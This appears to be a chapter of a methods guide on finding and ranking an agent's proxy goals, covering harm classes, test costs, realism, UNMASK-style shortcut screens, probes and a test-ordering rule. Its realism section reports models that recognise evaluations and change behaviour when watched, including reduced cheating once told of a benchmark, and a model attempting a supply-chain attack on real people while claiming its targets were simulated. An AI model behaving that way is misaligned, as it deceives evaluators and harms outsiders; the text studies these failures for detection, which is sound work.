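Some training methods tie harm and likelihood together more closely. *Minimax regret* training looks for the levels where the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best possible return) is highest and trains the agent on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy comes within ε of the best possible result by this standard, its average shortfall in deployment is at most ε, whichever of the available levels it meets. In the corner maze, when 1% of levels contained counterexamples, every regret-based method they tried worked, while ordinary training failed.

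The guarantee depends on how well the search finds bad levels. In the game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own play. Methods that can't create counterexamples also don't help when training contains none, but a version that could edit levels to produce them prevented the failure. An investigator should find out which method trained the agent before counting a candidate's severity as evidence against that candidate.

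### When nobody can score the intended goal

Many tasks have no reward function from which to calculate regret. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, where no program can work out the best possible return for a patient. Treatment often involves asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A therapist that pursued short periods of resistance for their own sake might repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely and never cure anyone.

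Even with a score, somebody has to decide what counts as serious. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward without formally defining "low". Where there is no score, the investigator can sort candidates into harm classes, each with written examples. For the therapist, they might look like this:

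| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor inconvenience | sessions run ten minutes too long |
| 2 | Real harm that people can reverse | treatment stalls for two months until a clinician takes over |
| 3 | Lasting harm, or harm to people outside the treatment | the system keeps a patient in crisis doing exercises instead of calling for help |

Before anyone rates the candidates, the investigator should describe what an agent pursuing each one would do in several realistic situations, so that nobody adjusts the examples to fit a favourite suspicion. Two people then rate the descriptions independently, without seeing how likely each candidate is. If they disagree, they compare reasons, and if they still disagree, the candidate keeps the higher class with a note of the dispute. This procedure borrows from ordinary rating practice, and nobody seems to have tested it on agents' goals.

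Raw agreement can flatter the raters, because two people who put nearly everything in class 1 will often agree by chance. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate to expect by chance. If the raters agree on 15 of 20 candidates and chance alone would produce 35% agreement, κ is (0.75 − 0.35)/0.65, or about 0.62. A value near zero suggests that the class descriptions are too vague to use.

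The class numbers only rank severity. Class 3 isn't three times as bad as class 1, so multiplying a class number by β would produce a figure with no clear meaning. It is better to record the class and the estimated β side by side, as in "class 3, in perhaps 1% of conversations".

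## Estimating the cost and realism of the separating shift

To test a candidate, an investigator needs a *separating shift*, a change to the environment after which the candidate and the intended goal require different behaviour. Some shifts take an afternoon to build and others take months, so it can make sense to test one candidate before another that is equally worrying. A shift that is quick to build can also give misleading results, so a fair estimate of the work includes the checks that would catch this.

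### What a decorrelation test costs

Running a finished agent is usually the cheapest part. Abdel Sadek and colleagues evaluated each agent for 512 steps in each of 256 levels, about 131,000 steps in all, after training it for at least 200 million. Most of the cost lies elsewhere:

- building the situations, which includes looking at the images the agent will actually receive
- retraining, if the existing agent can't run in the new environment
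- baselines, which are extra runs showing what an indifferent or incompetent agent would do
- repeated seeds, if the conclusion is meant to cover the training method as well as one agent
- interpreting the results, which often leads to more tests.

It is easy to underestimate how much compute interpreting a result will take. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used about 1,200 GPU-hours for their main experiments and roughly 2,660 more for additional ones. They were comparing training methods, so testing a single agent would take far less, but the follow-up could still require more compute than the first test.

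Extra tests take little compute once the agents are trained. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each of 100 agents in 14 set-ups of 1,000 levels. A capable agent needed about 4 steps per level, so the tests took roughly 5.6 million steps in total, compared with 10 million to train a single agent.

### What the simplified maze gave up

After Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the maze, a training run took 40 GPU-minutes instead of about 40 GPU-hours, mainly because the agents needed fewer steps to learn. The table shows what they changed.

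| Feature | Original maze | Simplified maze |
|---|---|---|
| Size | varied from 3×3 to 25×25 | always 5×5 |
| Dead ends | present | removed |
| Objects | slightly irregular shapes in mismatched shades | redrawn lines and gems in eight pure colours |
| Backgrounds | random textures | textures at first, plain black or grey in later experiments |

Some of these changes also improved the test. Without dead ends, one object can't block the only route to the other. Langosco and colleagues had to exclude cases where this happened from their count.

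But the agents also had less to learn. In the original maze, an agent has to search long corridors, sometimes for a goal it can't see, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest it may learn a rule such as following the left-hand wall. A 5×5 maze requires little searching. The researchers acknowledge that their maze may not be varied enough for agents to learn meaningful generalisations, and they expect agents in more complex visual environments to show a preference between colour and shape.

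Rebuilding the environment also means training new agents, which may learn something different from the original agents. The first agent trained in the simplified maze chose the yellow gem over the red line, as the original agents had. That is reassuring, but several different goals would lead to the same choice.

It makes sense to find out which comparison is informative in the environment that is easier to run experiments in, then run that comparison on the original agent. Here the informative comparison was the green line, which showed that the agents relied on single colour channels. Putting a green line in the original maze would require no retraining.

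### How a cheap shift can spoil the answer

An agent that is lost may reach either object by luck, which looks like having no preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore recorded the length of each episode separately from the agent's choice. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average and a randomly moving agent took 96, while the original game cut episodes off at 500. But the average can mislead. An agent that takes 4 steps in 60% of levels and gets stuck until step 500 in the rest has a mean of about 202 and a median of 4. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this, but reporting both figures takes no extra effort.

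Doing better than random movement isn't enough to show that an agent is pursuing an object. Some agents averaged 38 steps when both objects were invisible, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know how the agents did this. So an agent that takes 38 steps when it can see the objects may not be using them.

Agents also touch objects by accident. In the simplified maze, the invisible-object baseline was about 20%, so an agent that always heads for the gem would appear to choose it in only about 80% of runs. If accidents are equally likely in both directions, and the agent heads for the gem in a share p of runs, the share of runs in which it takes the gem is

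0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

An agent that takes the gem in 65% of runs would then be heading for it in 75%. The 20% baseline comes from small mazes with two objects, so the investigator should measure it again after changing the layout. Accidents alone could explain an agent taking an object in 25% of 100 runs, but 25% of 1,000 runs would be clearly above the baseline.

The feature may also be hard to see. Shrinking the original maze images to 64×64 pixels left each square of the largest mazes only 2 or 3 pixels wide, so the line was invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

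To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the two objects disappear independently and an agent that can see only one of them goes to that one. Suppose also that an agent that sees neither ends up at each equally often.

| What the agent prefers | Share of runs in which it takes the gem |
|---|---|
| The line | 45% |
| Neither | 65% |
| The gem | 85% |

Langosco and colleagues' agent took the gem 89% of the time, so visibility alone probably doesn't explain their result. But an agent that strongly preferred lines would have looked almost indifferent in this test. Investigators can avoid the problem by viewing each level at the agent's resolution and discarding any where either object isn't visible.

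Changing one feature often changes others. The original maze test changed the number of objects from one to two, along with their colour and shape. Among the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, one lost much of its ability when the maze contained two white lines. That agent's choice between any two objects would be misleading, and a control run with two copies of the familiar object would reveal this. Correcting an unwanted difference can also have side effects. A grey background removed one between red and green lines, as expected, but the agents navigated much worse.

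Changing one thing and holding the rest fixed is safer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 versions of one maze with the same walls and starting point, moving only the cheese. This revealed blind spots, cheese positions where an agent did badly although it did well with others. But moving the cheese also changes the length of the route. An investigator can test whether distance explains the failures by leaving the cheese in the corner and starting the mouse further away. If the mouse manages long routes to the corner but not equally long routes elsewhere, distance isn't the explanation.

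### Two meanings of realism

A test can be unrealistic because the situation could never occur in deployment or because the agent doesn't treat it as ordinary, and either can happen without the other. No normal CoinRun level has an end wall that the agent can pass through, yet the agent ran on through it as competently as before. A coding task copied from a real project could easily come up in deployment, but a language model might still take it for a test.

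The people who will run the agent are best placed to judge whether a situation could occur. They can search past records for similar cases and work out roughly how common those cases are, which also helps estimate β, the share of deployment situations that are distinguishing.

For a small maze agent, treating a situation as ordinary mostly means navigating as well as usual. Language models can also suspect that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) put the rate of such suspicion at 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and at 20.6% for some experimental models.

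Models often don't mention that they suspect a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Searching a model's output for remarks about testing would therefore miss most cases.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested spoils the test only if it changes the model's behaviour, and developers don't always measure that. In its latest system card, the safety report published with a model, Anthropic reported that awareness of a test had influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

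We can't assume which way signs of evaluation will shift a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the previous version's. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, and a false purpose moved them in the opposite direction from the true one.

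An investigator can run the test once as it stands, once with a line saying that it is a test, and once with a line giving a false purpose. If the results differ, the original result probably depends on how the model interpreted the situation. If they don't, the test may still be unrealistic, because telling a model that it is being tested adds little if it already suspects so. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* makes the more general objection that checking any measure of suspicion requires data from deployment, which an investigator may not have before release.

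### Where separating situations come from

The table compares four sources. The entries are judgements, and a particular project could easily reverse some of them.

| Source | Price | Could it occur in deployment? | Will the agent treat it as ordinary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples in logs | low, if there are any | yes, it already has | usually |
| Edited inputs | low | sometimes | not if the edit looks odd |
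| Altered simulator | high to build, low per run | depends on the simulator | depends on the simulator |
| Field trial | high | yes | usually |

Training logs won't help with a candidate that had no counterexamples in training, but records from an earlier deployment might. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes real conversations, stripped of identifying details, and has a new model continue them from the original opening. Outsiders can do something similar with public data. OpenAI had five of its models write new final replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and compared the rates of bad behaviour with estimates from its own traffic. OpenAI cautions that older conversations may miss current failures because people now use AI differently.

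If one conversation in 5,000 separates a candidate from the intended goal, a collection of 100,000 conversations would contain about 20 examples. Replaying them works best when a single reply reveals the goal, because the logged user's later messages respond to something the new model never wrote.

Editing an input can create a situation that isn't in the logs, such as a maze image with the cheese redrawn elsewhere. This is easy for a single decision. Over a whole episode, the edited object has to stay in place and respond when the agent reaches it, which more or less requires building a simulator. Edited text needs separate checks.

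How much work a simulator takes to build depends on what already exists. Moving the coin in CoinRun requires only a small change to the program that generates levels, while building a factory simulator could take months. But once a simulator works, it can produce thousands of situations, and it may also be usable for testing other candidates.

Field trials give the most realistic conditions but usually allow few runs. Even after 50 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. If the agent has a harmful goal, the trial may also cause the harm it was meant to detect, so field trials may be unsuitable for the most dangerous candidates.

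Simulated tests can cause real harm too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had no part in the exercise. If an agent has access to outside systems, the estimate should include the cost of containing it.

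### When an unrealistic test is still worth running

An unrealistic test can reveal a proxy goal more reliably than it can rule one out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance an agent pursues a candidate goal. If it does, it shows the suspicious behaviour 90% of the time in a realistic test but only 30% of the time in an unrealistic one, perhaps because it often recognises the test. If it doesn't, it shows the behaviour 2% of the time in either test.

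| Result | Chance that the agent pursues the candidate, after a realistic test | After an unrealistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious behaviour | 98% | 94% |
| No suspicious behaviour | 9% | 42% |

A positive result from the unrealistic test is almost as informative as one from a realistic test, but a pass barely lowers the suspicion. The positive result is this informative only if false alarms are rare. If the strange situation confused innocent agents into the same behaviour 20% of the time, a positive result would raise the probability only to 60%.

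Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. When they recreated the incident, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

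An unrealistic test is worth running when it takes little effort and a positive result would change the investigator's next step, or when a realistic test would be too dangerous. It can also separate candidates that ordinary situations cannot, as the passable wall did in CoinRun. It is a poor choice if the investigator mainly wants a reason to drop a candidate.

### A cost sheet for one candidate

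In this example, a mouse has learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. The candidate proxy is "go to the corner", and the separating shift moves the cheese. The numbers are illustrative except for the training compute, which assumes 40 GPU-minutes per run, as in the simplified maze.

| Item | Staff hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write the maze generator and inspect images at the agent's resolution | 6 | 0 |
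| Run the agent in 1,000 mazes with the cheese moved | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Run it in 1,000 mazes with equally long routes to cheese in the corner | 1 | 0.1 |
| Run it with the moved cheese invisible, as a baseline for accidents | 1 | 0.1 |
| Watch recordings and interpret the results | 8 | 0 |
| **Total for one agent** | **16.5** | **0.3** |
| Train and test ten more agents with different seeds | 3 | 7 |
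| **Total with extra seeds** | **19.5** | **7.3** |

At $60 per staff hour and $2 per GPU-hour, testing the one agent costs about $990, and adding ten seeds brings the total to about $1,185. If each training run took 40 GPU-hours, as in the original maze, that total would be about $1,970. The estimates of staff time are the least certain. If the maze generator took twice as long to write, it would add $360, which is more than the roughly $195 for the ten extra seeds in the first estimate.

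The sheet should also record both kinds of realism. The cheese might be away from the corner in 30% of the mazes where people use the mouse, so the situation could occur. The mouse will probably treat it as ordinary, because only the position of the cheese has changed. The run with equally long routes would show whether distance alone causes trouble.

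## Screening candidates cheaply on the trained agent

In the mouse example, testing one candidate took 16.5 staff hours, so testing forty would be impractical. The trained agent already exists, and its training logs usually do too. An investigator can check every candidate against these without building a new environment, then choose which ones to put through a full decorrelation test.

The most complete published example is UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's system for finding shortcuts in text classifiers. In their main task, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They tested two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on a collection of sentence pairs called MNLI.

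### From 625 candidates to ten

UNMASK starts with 5,000 training pairs and narrows the list in five steps:

1. **Propose.** GPT-4o reads small batches of pairs without their labels and suggests surface patterns that the task doesn't require. Each suggestion comes with a line of code that checks for the pattern. One rule is true if the first sentence contains "always", "all" or "every" and the second contains "never", "none" or "no".
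2. **Repair.** After a first pass removes candidates with near-identical descriptions, a second language model compares each rule's results with its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty rules.
3. **Merge by overlap.** Two candidates merge if their descriptions and code are similar and they are true of largely the same pairs.
4. **Test the association, then replicate it.** A statistical test on 70% of the pairs looks for candidates that go along with a label more often than chance would explain. The survivors have to pass again on the other 30%.
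5. **Score.** The ten highest-scoring candidates go forward, with only one from each group of rules that tend to be true together.

Step 4 uses a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the candidates that pass. It is less strict than a Bonferroni correction, so it discards fewer real associations.

The score combines three measures. *Precision* is the share of pairs matching the rule that have the associated label. *Coverage* is the share of pairs with that label that match the rule. The *odds ratio* is the odds of the label when the rule is true, divided by the odds when it is false. The score is then

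score = (L + coverage + precision) / 3,

where L is the logarithm of the odds ratio, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The rule about "always" and "never" ranked first, with an odds ratio of 10.01, a precision of 0.83 and a coverage of 1.0%. Those figures imply that it matched only about six of the 1,500 pairs held back for replication, and that five of those six were contradictions.

The repair step also missed some errors. In a separate experiment on film reviews, one candidate was supposed to detect "favorite" near a negation, but its code looks for the letters "no" anywhere in the review, so "know" counts as a negation. Anyone who uses this method for agents should look at some of the situations each rule picks out.

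### The reliance screen

Everything up to this point describes the training data. The next step examines the model's predictions.

The informative examples are those where the cue is present but its usual label is wrong. One such pair is "The shop opens every day" and "There is no day when the shop stays closed". It matches the rule about "always" and "never", which usually indicates a contradiction, but the first sentence implies the second. A model that relies on the cue will tend to label the pair a contradiction.

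For a cue associated with label k, Ravuru and Srivastava calculate

r_present = P(model predicts k, given that the cue is present and the correct label is not k)

and compare it with the rate at which the model predicts k when the cue is absent. If r_present is higher, with a significance level of 1%, the candidate passes. As an invented example, a model might call 30% of the misleading pairs contradictions, against 8% of comparable pairs without the cue. This requires only existing examples and the model's predictions, so it costs almost nothing.

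A high r_present doesn't prove that the model uses the cue. Sentences with "every" and "no" may be harder to understand, or may contain some other pattern that the model uses.

The screen can also miss a shortcut if the model has memorised the exceptions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to judge the brightness of a small square when the background brightness nearly always predicted the answer. Only 16 of the 800 training images were exceptions. The network classified all 16 correctly, but on new images its accuracy for one type of exception was 1.8%. A reliance screen on the training images would have missed the shortcut. UNMASK runs its screen on training data, which caused no visible problem there, but it is safer to use examples the model hasn't seen.

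### What the costly stage showed

Ravuru and Srivastava test whether a model uses a cue by removing it. GPT-4o edits a pair so that the rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. A program checks that the rule is false, and a second language model checks the label without being given the expected answer. A candidate counts as confirmed if the edits lower the tested model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

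The table gives the number of candidates left at each stage, including those for a second task, detecting toxic online comments.

| Stage | Sentence pairs | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 625 | 1,695 |
| After merging similar descriptions | 395 | 506 |
| After checking and repairing the rules | 301 | 418 |
| After merging by overlap | 172 | 223 |
| Selected by association and score | 10 | 10 |
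| Passed the reliance screen on BERT | 10 | 10 |
| Confirmed on BERT | 9 | 10 |
| Passed the reliance screen on RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| Confirmed on RoBERTa | 6 | 10 |

The reliance screen removed no candidates in either task, so it saved no work. The edits did separate the candidates. The next table lists the ten candidates for sentence pairs in order of score.

| Pattern | Odds ratio | Coverage | Pairs tested | BERT | RoBERTa |
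|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second | 10.01 | 1.0% | 27 | no | no |
| More than two words in common | 3.49 | 88.5% | 106 | yes | yes |
| "All" or similar in one sentence, "none" or similar in the other | 8.05 | 1.6% | 47 | yes | no |
| "Never", "none" or "nothing" in only one sentence | 5.58 | 6.4% | 152 | yes | yes |
| "There", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | 5.39 | 4.2% | 78 | yes | no |
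| Over half the words in common | 3.18 | 38.7% | 188 | yes | yes |
| High overlap relative to all the words used | 3.08 | 26.2% | 141 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | 2.86 | 31.6% | 421 | yes | yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | 3.26 | 9.1% | 93 | yes | yes |
| "And" or "but" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | 3.35 | 2.0% | 75 | yes | no |

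The score was a poor guide to what the models used. RoBERTa used only two of the five highest-scoring patterns but four of the five lowest. Coverage was a much better guide, since RoBERTa used all six patterns with coverage above 5% and none of the four below it. This comparison covers only ten patterns, and rare ones are harder to confirm because fewer pairs contain them, but the same edits were enough to confirm three of the four rare patterns on BERT. For agents, this suggests recording how often a candidate was present in training as well as how reliably it tracked reward.

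The models may use the top candidate even though the test didn't confirm it. Removing it lowered the predicted probability by an average of 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 points for negation in the second sentence, which was confirmed on both models. With only 27 pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it measured. Ravuru and Srivastava think the result is consistent with the models not using the cue, but it is weak evidence either way.

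In two datasets of film reviews, the candidates were words such as "superb" and "terrible". Five candidates in one dataset and eight in the other appeared often enough to test, and the edits confirmed none of the 13. All eight in the second dataset had passed the reliance screen. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. A negative review that contains "superb" probably also contains some real praise, which could raise r_present even if the word makes no difference. Long reviews also contain many opinion words, so a model could use all of them and its output could barely change when one is removed.

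A full run cost $9.54 in language model fees, including $7.12 for making and checking the edits. The cost per candidate was under a dollar, so skipping the reliance screen would hardly matter. But a test on an agent can take days of staff time, so a screen would be worth having even if it removed only a few candidates.

### How far to trust edited text

A human reviewer checked 100 edits that the system had accepted. The label was still correct after 94 of them, and 98 had properly removed the pattern. For sentence pairs, the label was still correct in 45 of 50, and the five failures were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely".

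Even a few such failures could push the average fall in probability above the 3-point threshold. If 10% of edits weaken a contradiction, and the model's probability correctly falls by 50 points in each, the average fall is 5 points. In at least one case, there is evidence against this explanation. When the same edits removed "no" or "none" from the second sentence, BERT's probability fell clearly but RoBERTa's hardly changed. If the edits had changed the meaning, RoBERTa's probability should have fallen too.

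An edit can also remove several cues at once. One edit to a pair about temples in Nepal removed four candidates, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each of them. For online comments, Ravuru and Srivastava also removed one cue at a time. In that test, BERT used nine of the ten cues, all but interjections.

UNMASK only removes cues, but adding them gives a second check. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did both with reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. It looked for features that raise the score when a program adds them to the worse answer and lower the score when the program removes them from the better one. In one of its best set-ups, 65% of proposed features passed the first test, 59% passed the second and 48% passed both, so about a quarter of the features that worked when added failed when removed.

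### Looking for exceptions in an agent's logs

Nobody seems to have published a reliance screen for agents' goals, so this procedure extends the one for text. It uses distinguishing situations in place of misleading sentence pairs.

1. Use the candidate's rule to find such situations in the logs, or in fresh levels from the original level generator.
2. Run the finished agent in them. The logged actions may come from a much earlier version of the agent.
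3. Count how often it does what the candidate predicts.
4. Compare this with how often an agent that ignored the candidate would do the same by accident.

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, or 20 of 2,000 fresh ones. The mouse visits the corner first in 12 of those 20. A mouse heading straight for the cheese would pass through the corner in about 20% of such mazes, or 4 of the 20, and would do so in 12 or more only about once in 10,000 times. The candidate therefore moves up the list, but it still needs a test that controls for other differences, such as longer routes.

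A negative result is much weaker evidence when there are few exceptions. The table assumes that an indifferent mouse visits the corner 20% of the time. The second column gives the smallest number of visits that such a mouse would reach less than 5% of the time. The last two columns give the chance of missing a mouse that does pursue the corner, depending on how consistently it does so.

| Exceptions | Visits needed | Missed if the mouse visits the corner 60% of the time | Missed if it does so 40% of the time |
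|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 66% | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 17% | 63% |
| 20 | 8 | 2% | 42% |

The screen doesn't work for candidates with no exceptions in training, such as "move right" in CoinRun. The investigator should record them as unscreened. Many of the most suspicious candidates will be in this group.

The screen also requires someone to know what the intended goal called for in each situation. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, rank suspected biases in reward models without knowing which answers are better. They rank attributes such as length and confidence by how strongly each varies with the score, then by how much the scores change after they edit the model to depend less on that attribute, and add the two ranks. This shows which attributes influence the scores in a new dataset, but not whether the influence is a mistake, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

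### The critic and the end wall in CoinRun

When the logs contain no exceptions, another option is to look inside the agent for its goal. The CoinRun agents were trained with PPO, an algorithm that trains an *actor* to choose actions and a *critic* to estimate how much reward is still to come. The critic seemed well suited to this search, because if its estimate rises when an object comes into view, the agent might well be pursuing that object.

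Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also made *attribution maps*, which colour each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would affect the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

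An investigator with only these results would have ranked "reach the end wall" above "move right". But the passable-wall test favored "move right", because the agent ran on through the wall all 114 times. In a typical episode, the agent kept going even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

The actor and critic can learn different proxies because the critic's estimates help determine which actions the algorithm reinforces during training, but the actor doesn't use them when it chooses an action. Moving right and heading for the wall were also equivalent in every training level, so learning different proxies wouldn't have reduced the reward.

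The critic correctly suggested that the coin mattered little, which is the main thing a designer would want to know. It was misleading only about which proxy had replaced the coin. An investigator could make the same comparison using the actor's action probabilities, for example by removing the wall from an image and checking whether the agent is still most likely to move right. That would be closer to the agent's behaviour, although an edited image can confuse an agent too.

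### Attribution maps

Langosco and colleagues often found the sign of an attribution hard to interpret, and dangerous buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the critic's estimate. They therefore used only the size of the attributions, and concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat.

Attribution maps have a more basic limitation for studying agents' goals, because they can highlight only things that occupy pixels, such as the wall, and not a direction such as "move right". An investigator who ranked candidates by attribution would favour objects over directions, which would have been a mistake in CoinRun.

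People also draw weak conclusions from attribution maps that correctly show what a network relies on. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), a network trained to tell birds from dogs had learned to use the backgrounds, and scored 97% on pictures of the backgrounds alone. Participants who saw the maps for this network rejected it less convincingly than they rejected networks with other faults. A fault like this is even harder to detect when nobody knows what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) concludes that these methods may be ineffective in that case. One of its networks had learned to associate a tag on a medical image with patients who had not reached puberty.

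Sorting many maps into clusters can reveal different strategies without anyone looking at each map. Delzer and Bender tried this on several datasets, and it worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was background brightness. When the shortcut for recognising blond hair was the person's gender, they couldn't get usable clusters, and the maps often grouped by background colour instead. In tissue images where the shortcut was a colour cast, the clusters separated out a few images with a black bar across them. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have reproduced even their successful results.

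The unexpected clusters could still be useful. The black bar appeared in only one class, so it was a legitimate candidate that nobody had listed. Clustering seems better for suggesting new candidates than for ranking existing ones.

### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's internal activity. If a probe can predict how far away the corner is from the activity of the mouse's network, the network has that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the network may not be using it, since information can be left over from earlier processing.

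Researchers have checked whether models use the features that probes find by changing the internal activity and watching the output. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several such studies. Some found that the model used the features the probes had identified, while others found that it did not always use them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the internal features that a probe relied on with those that most affected a language model's choice between true and false. Many of the probe's features reflected the model's state without driving its behaviour.

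Probes can also miss a feature that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, probes could barely read the count from the parts of the network that represented the objects, yet changing those parts changed the answer. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the same parts, but changing them had little effect. Dropping every candidate that a probe can't find therefore risks dropping the proxy the agent uses.

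Probing an agent is also difficult when two candidate features always occur together. Training a probe for "distance to the corner" requires examples labelled with that distance. If the cheese was always in the corner, "distance to the cheese" gives the same labels, so the probe can't distinguish the two. Separating them requires images of mazes with the cheese somewhere else, and it may then be simpler to run the agent in those mazes.

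### When to drop a candidate and when to demote it

Demoting a candidate only delays its test, but dropping one by mistake could leave the agent's actual goal undiscovered, because nobody will ever test it. Whether a negative result justifies dropping a candidate depends on how often the screen misses real goals and how much harm the agent could do if that candidate were its goal.

Let p be the probability, before the screen, that the agent pursues the candidate. Let f be the screen's false-negative rate, the chance that it misses a goal the agent really has, and g its false-alarm rate. After a negative result, the remaining probability is

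pf / (pf + (1 − p)(1 − g)).

Multiplying this by the candidate's estimated harm gives the expected harm of not testing it. The table shows the result for two candidates from the earlier harm estimates, "stay close to the walls" (0.032 per maze) and "go to the corner" (0.21 per maze). Each starts at p = 20%, and f and g come from the log screen, assuming that the mouse follows the candidate in 60% of exceptions.

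| Exceptions checked | Remaining probability | Expected harm: stay close to the walls | Expected harm: go to the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 0.0046 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.0013 | 0.0087 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |

Suppose the people responsible for the mouse accept an expected harm of 0.002 per maze from each untested candidate. After 5 exceptions, they could only demote both candidates. After 10, they could drop "stay close to the walls" but not "go to the corner". After 20, they could drop both. If the mouse might follow a candidate in only 40% of exceptions, the remaining probability after 20 would be about 10%, and "go to the corner" would have to stay on the list even if its harm were also only 40% as large.

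The rule is to drop a candidate only if all three of these conditions hold, and otherwise to demote it:

- Someone has measured the screen's false-negative rate, or can calculate a believable upper limit for it.
- The expected harm of leaving the candidate untested is below a limit set in advance. Small harms add up, so an investigator who expects to drop 30 candidates should set the limit for all 30 together.
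- The worst plausible outcome is reversible. A candidate that could cause lasting harm should get a real test, however reassuring the screen.

The first condition rules out using a critic, an attribution map or a probe to drop candidates, since nobody knows how often these miss an agent's real goal. Even UNMASK's reliance screen has little evidence behind it. All nine cues that the edits confirmed on BERT had passed the screen, but with only nine cases, the false-negative rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. Those nine were also among the strongest associations in the data, and weaker ones may be easier to miss. Planting known proxy goals in agents would give a better estimate of the false-negative rate.

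The investigator can drop a candidate without any of this arithmetic if it is missing from the agent's inputs and nothing in those inputs could stand in for it. Every dropped candidate should stay in the record, with the screen's result and the number of exceptions that result is based on, so that someone can restore it if the agent later does something the remaining candidates don't explain.

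## Combining the estimates into a testing order

Each candidate now has a rough probability and estimates of its harm and of the effort needed to test it, and the investigator has to decide which test to run first. Engineers looking for faults in machines divide the probability of each possible fault by the effort of checking for it, and start with the highest ratio. The formula for proxy goals also has to include harm, because some do far more harm than others, and the chance that a test misses a goal that is there. Both formulas come from repair work and search theory, and neither seems to have a track record with agents' goals.

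### The ratio rule and its proof

Suppose the search stops at the first proxy goal found, perhaps because any proxy goal would mean retraining the agent. Let p be the probability that the agent pursues a candidate, and c the cost of testing for it. The rule is to test A before B if

p(A)/c(A) > p(B)/c(B).

Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, prove this for a machine with exactly one faulty part. Their proof swaps two neighbouring tests:

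1. Take any order in which B comes straight after A. Let R be the probability that the earlier tests find nothing.
2. The investigator pays for A with probability R, and for B only if A finds nothing either, which has probability R − p(A). The expected cost of the pair is R·c(A) + (R − p(A))·c(B).
3. With B first, it is R·c(B) + (R − p(B))·c(A).
4. The swap doesn't affect the other tests. The earlier ones come first either way, and the investigator reaches the later ones only if both A and B find nothing.
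5. Subtracting, A first saves p(A)·c(B) − p(B)·c(A). This is positive exactly when p(A)/c(A) > p(B)/c(B).
6. Any order that breaks the rule has a neighbouring pair the wrong way round, and swapping that pair lowers the expected cost. Repeating this until no such pair remains leaves the candidates in order of their ratios.

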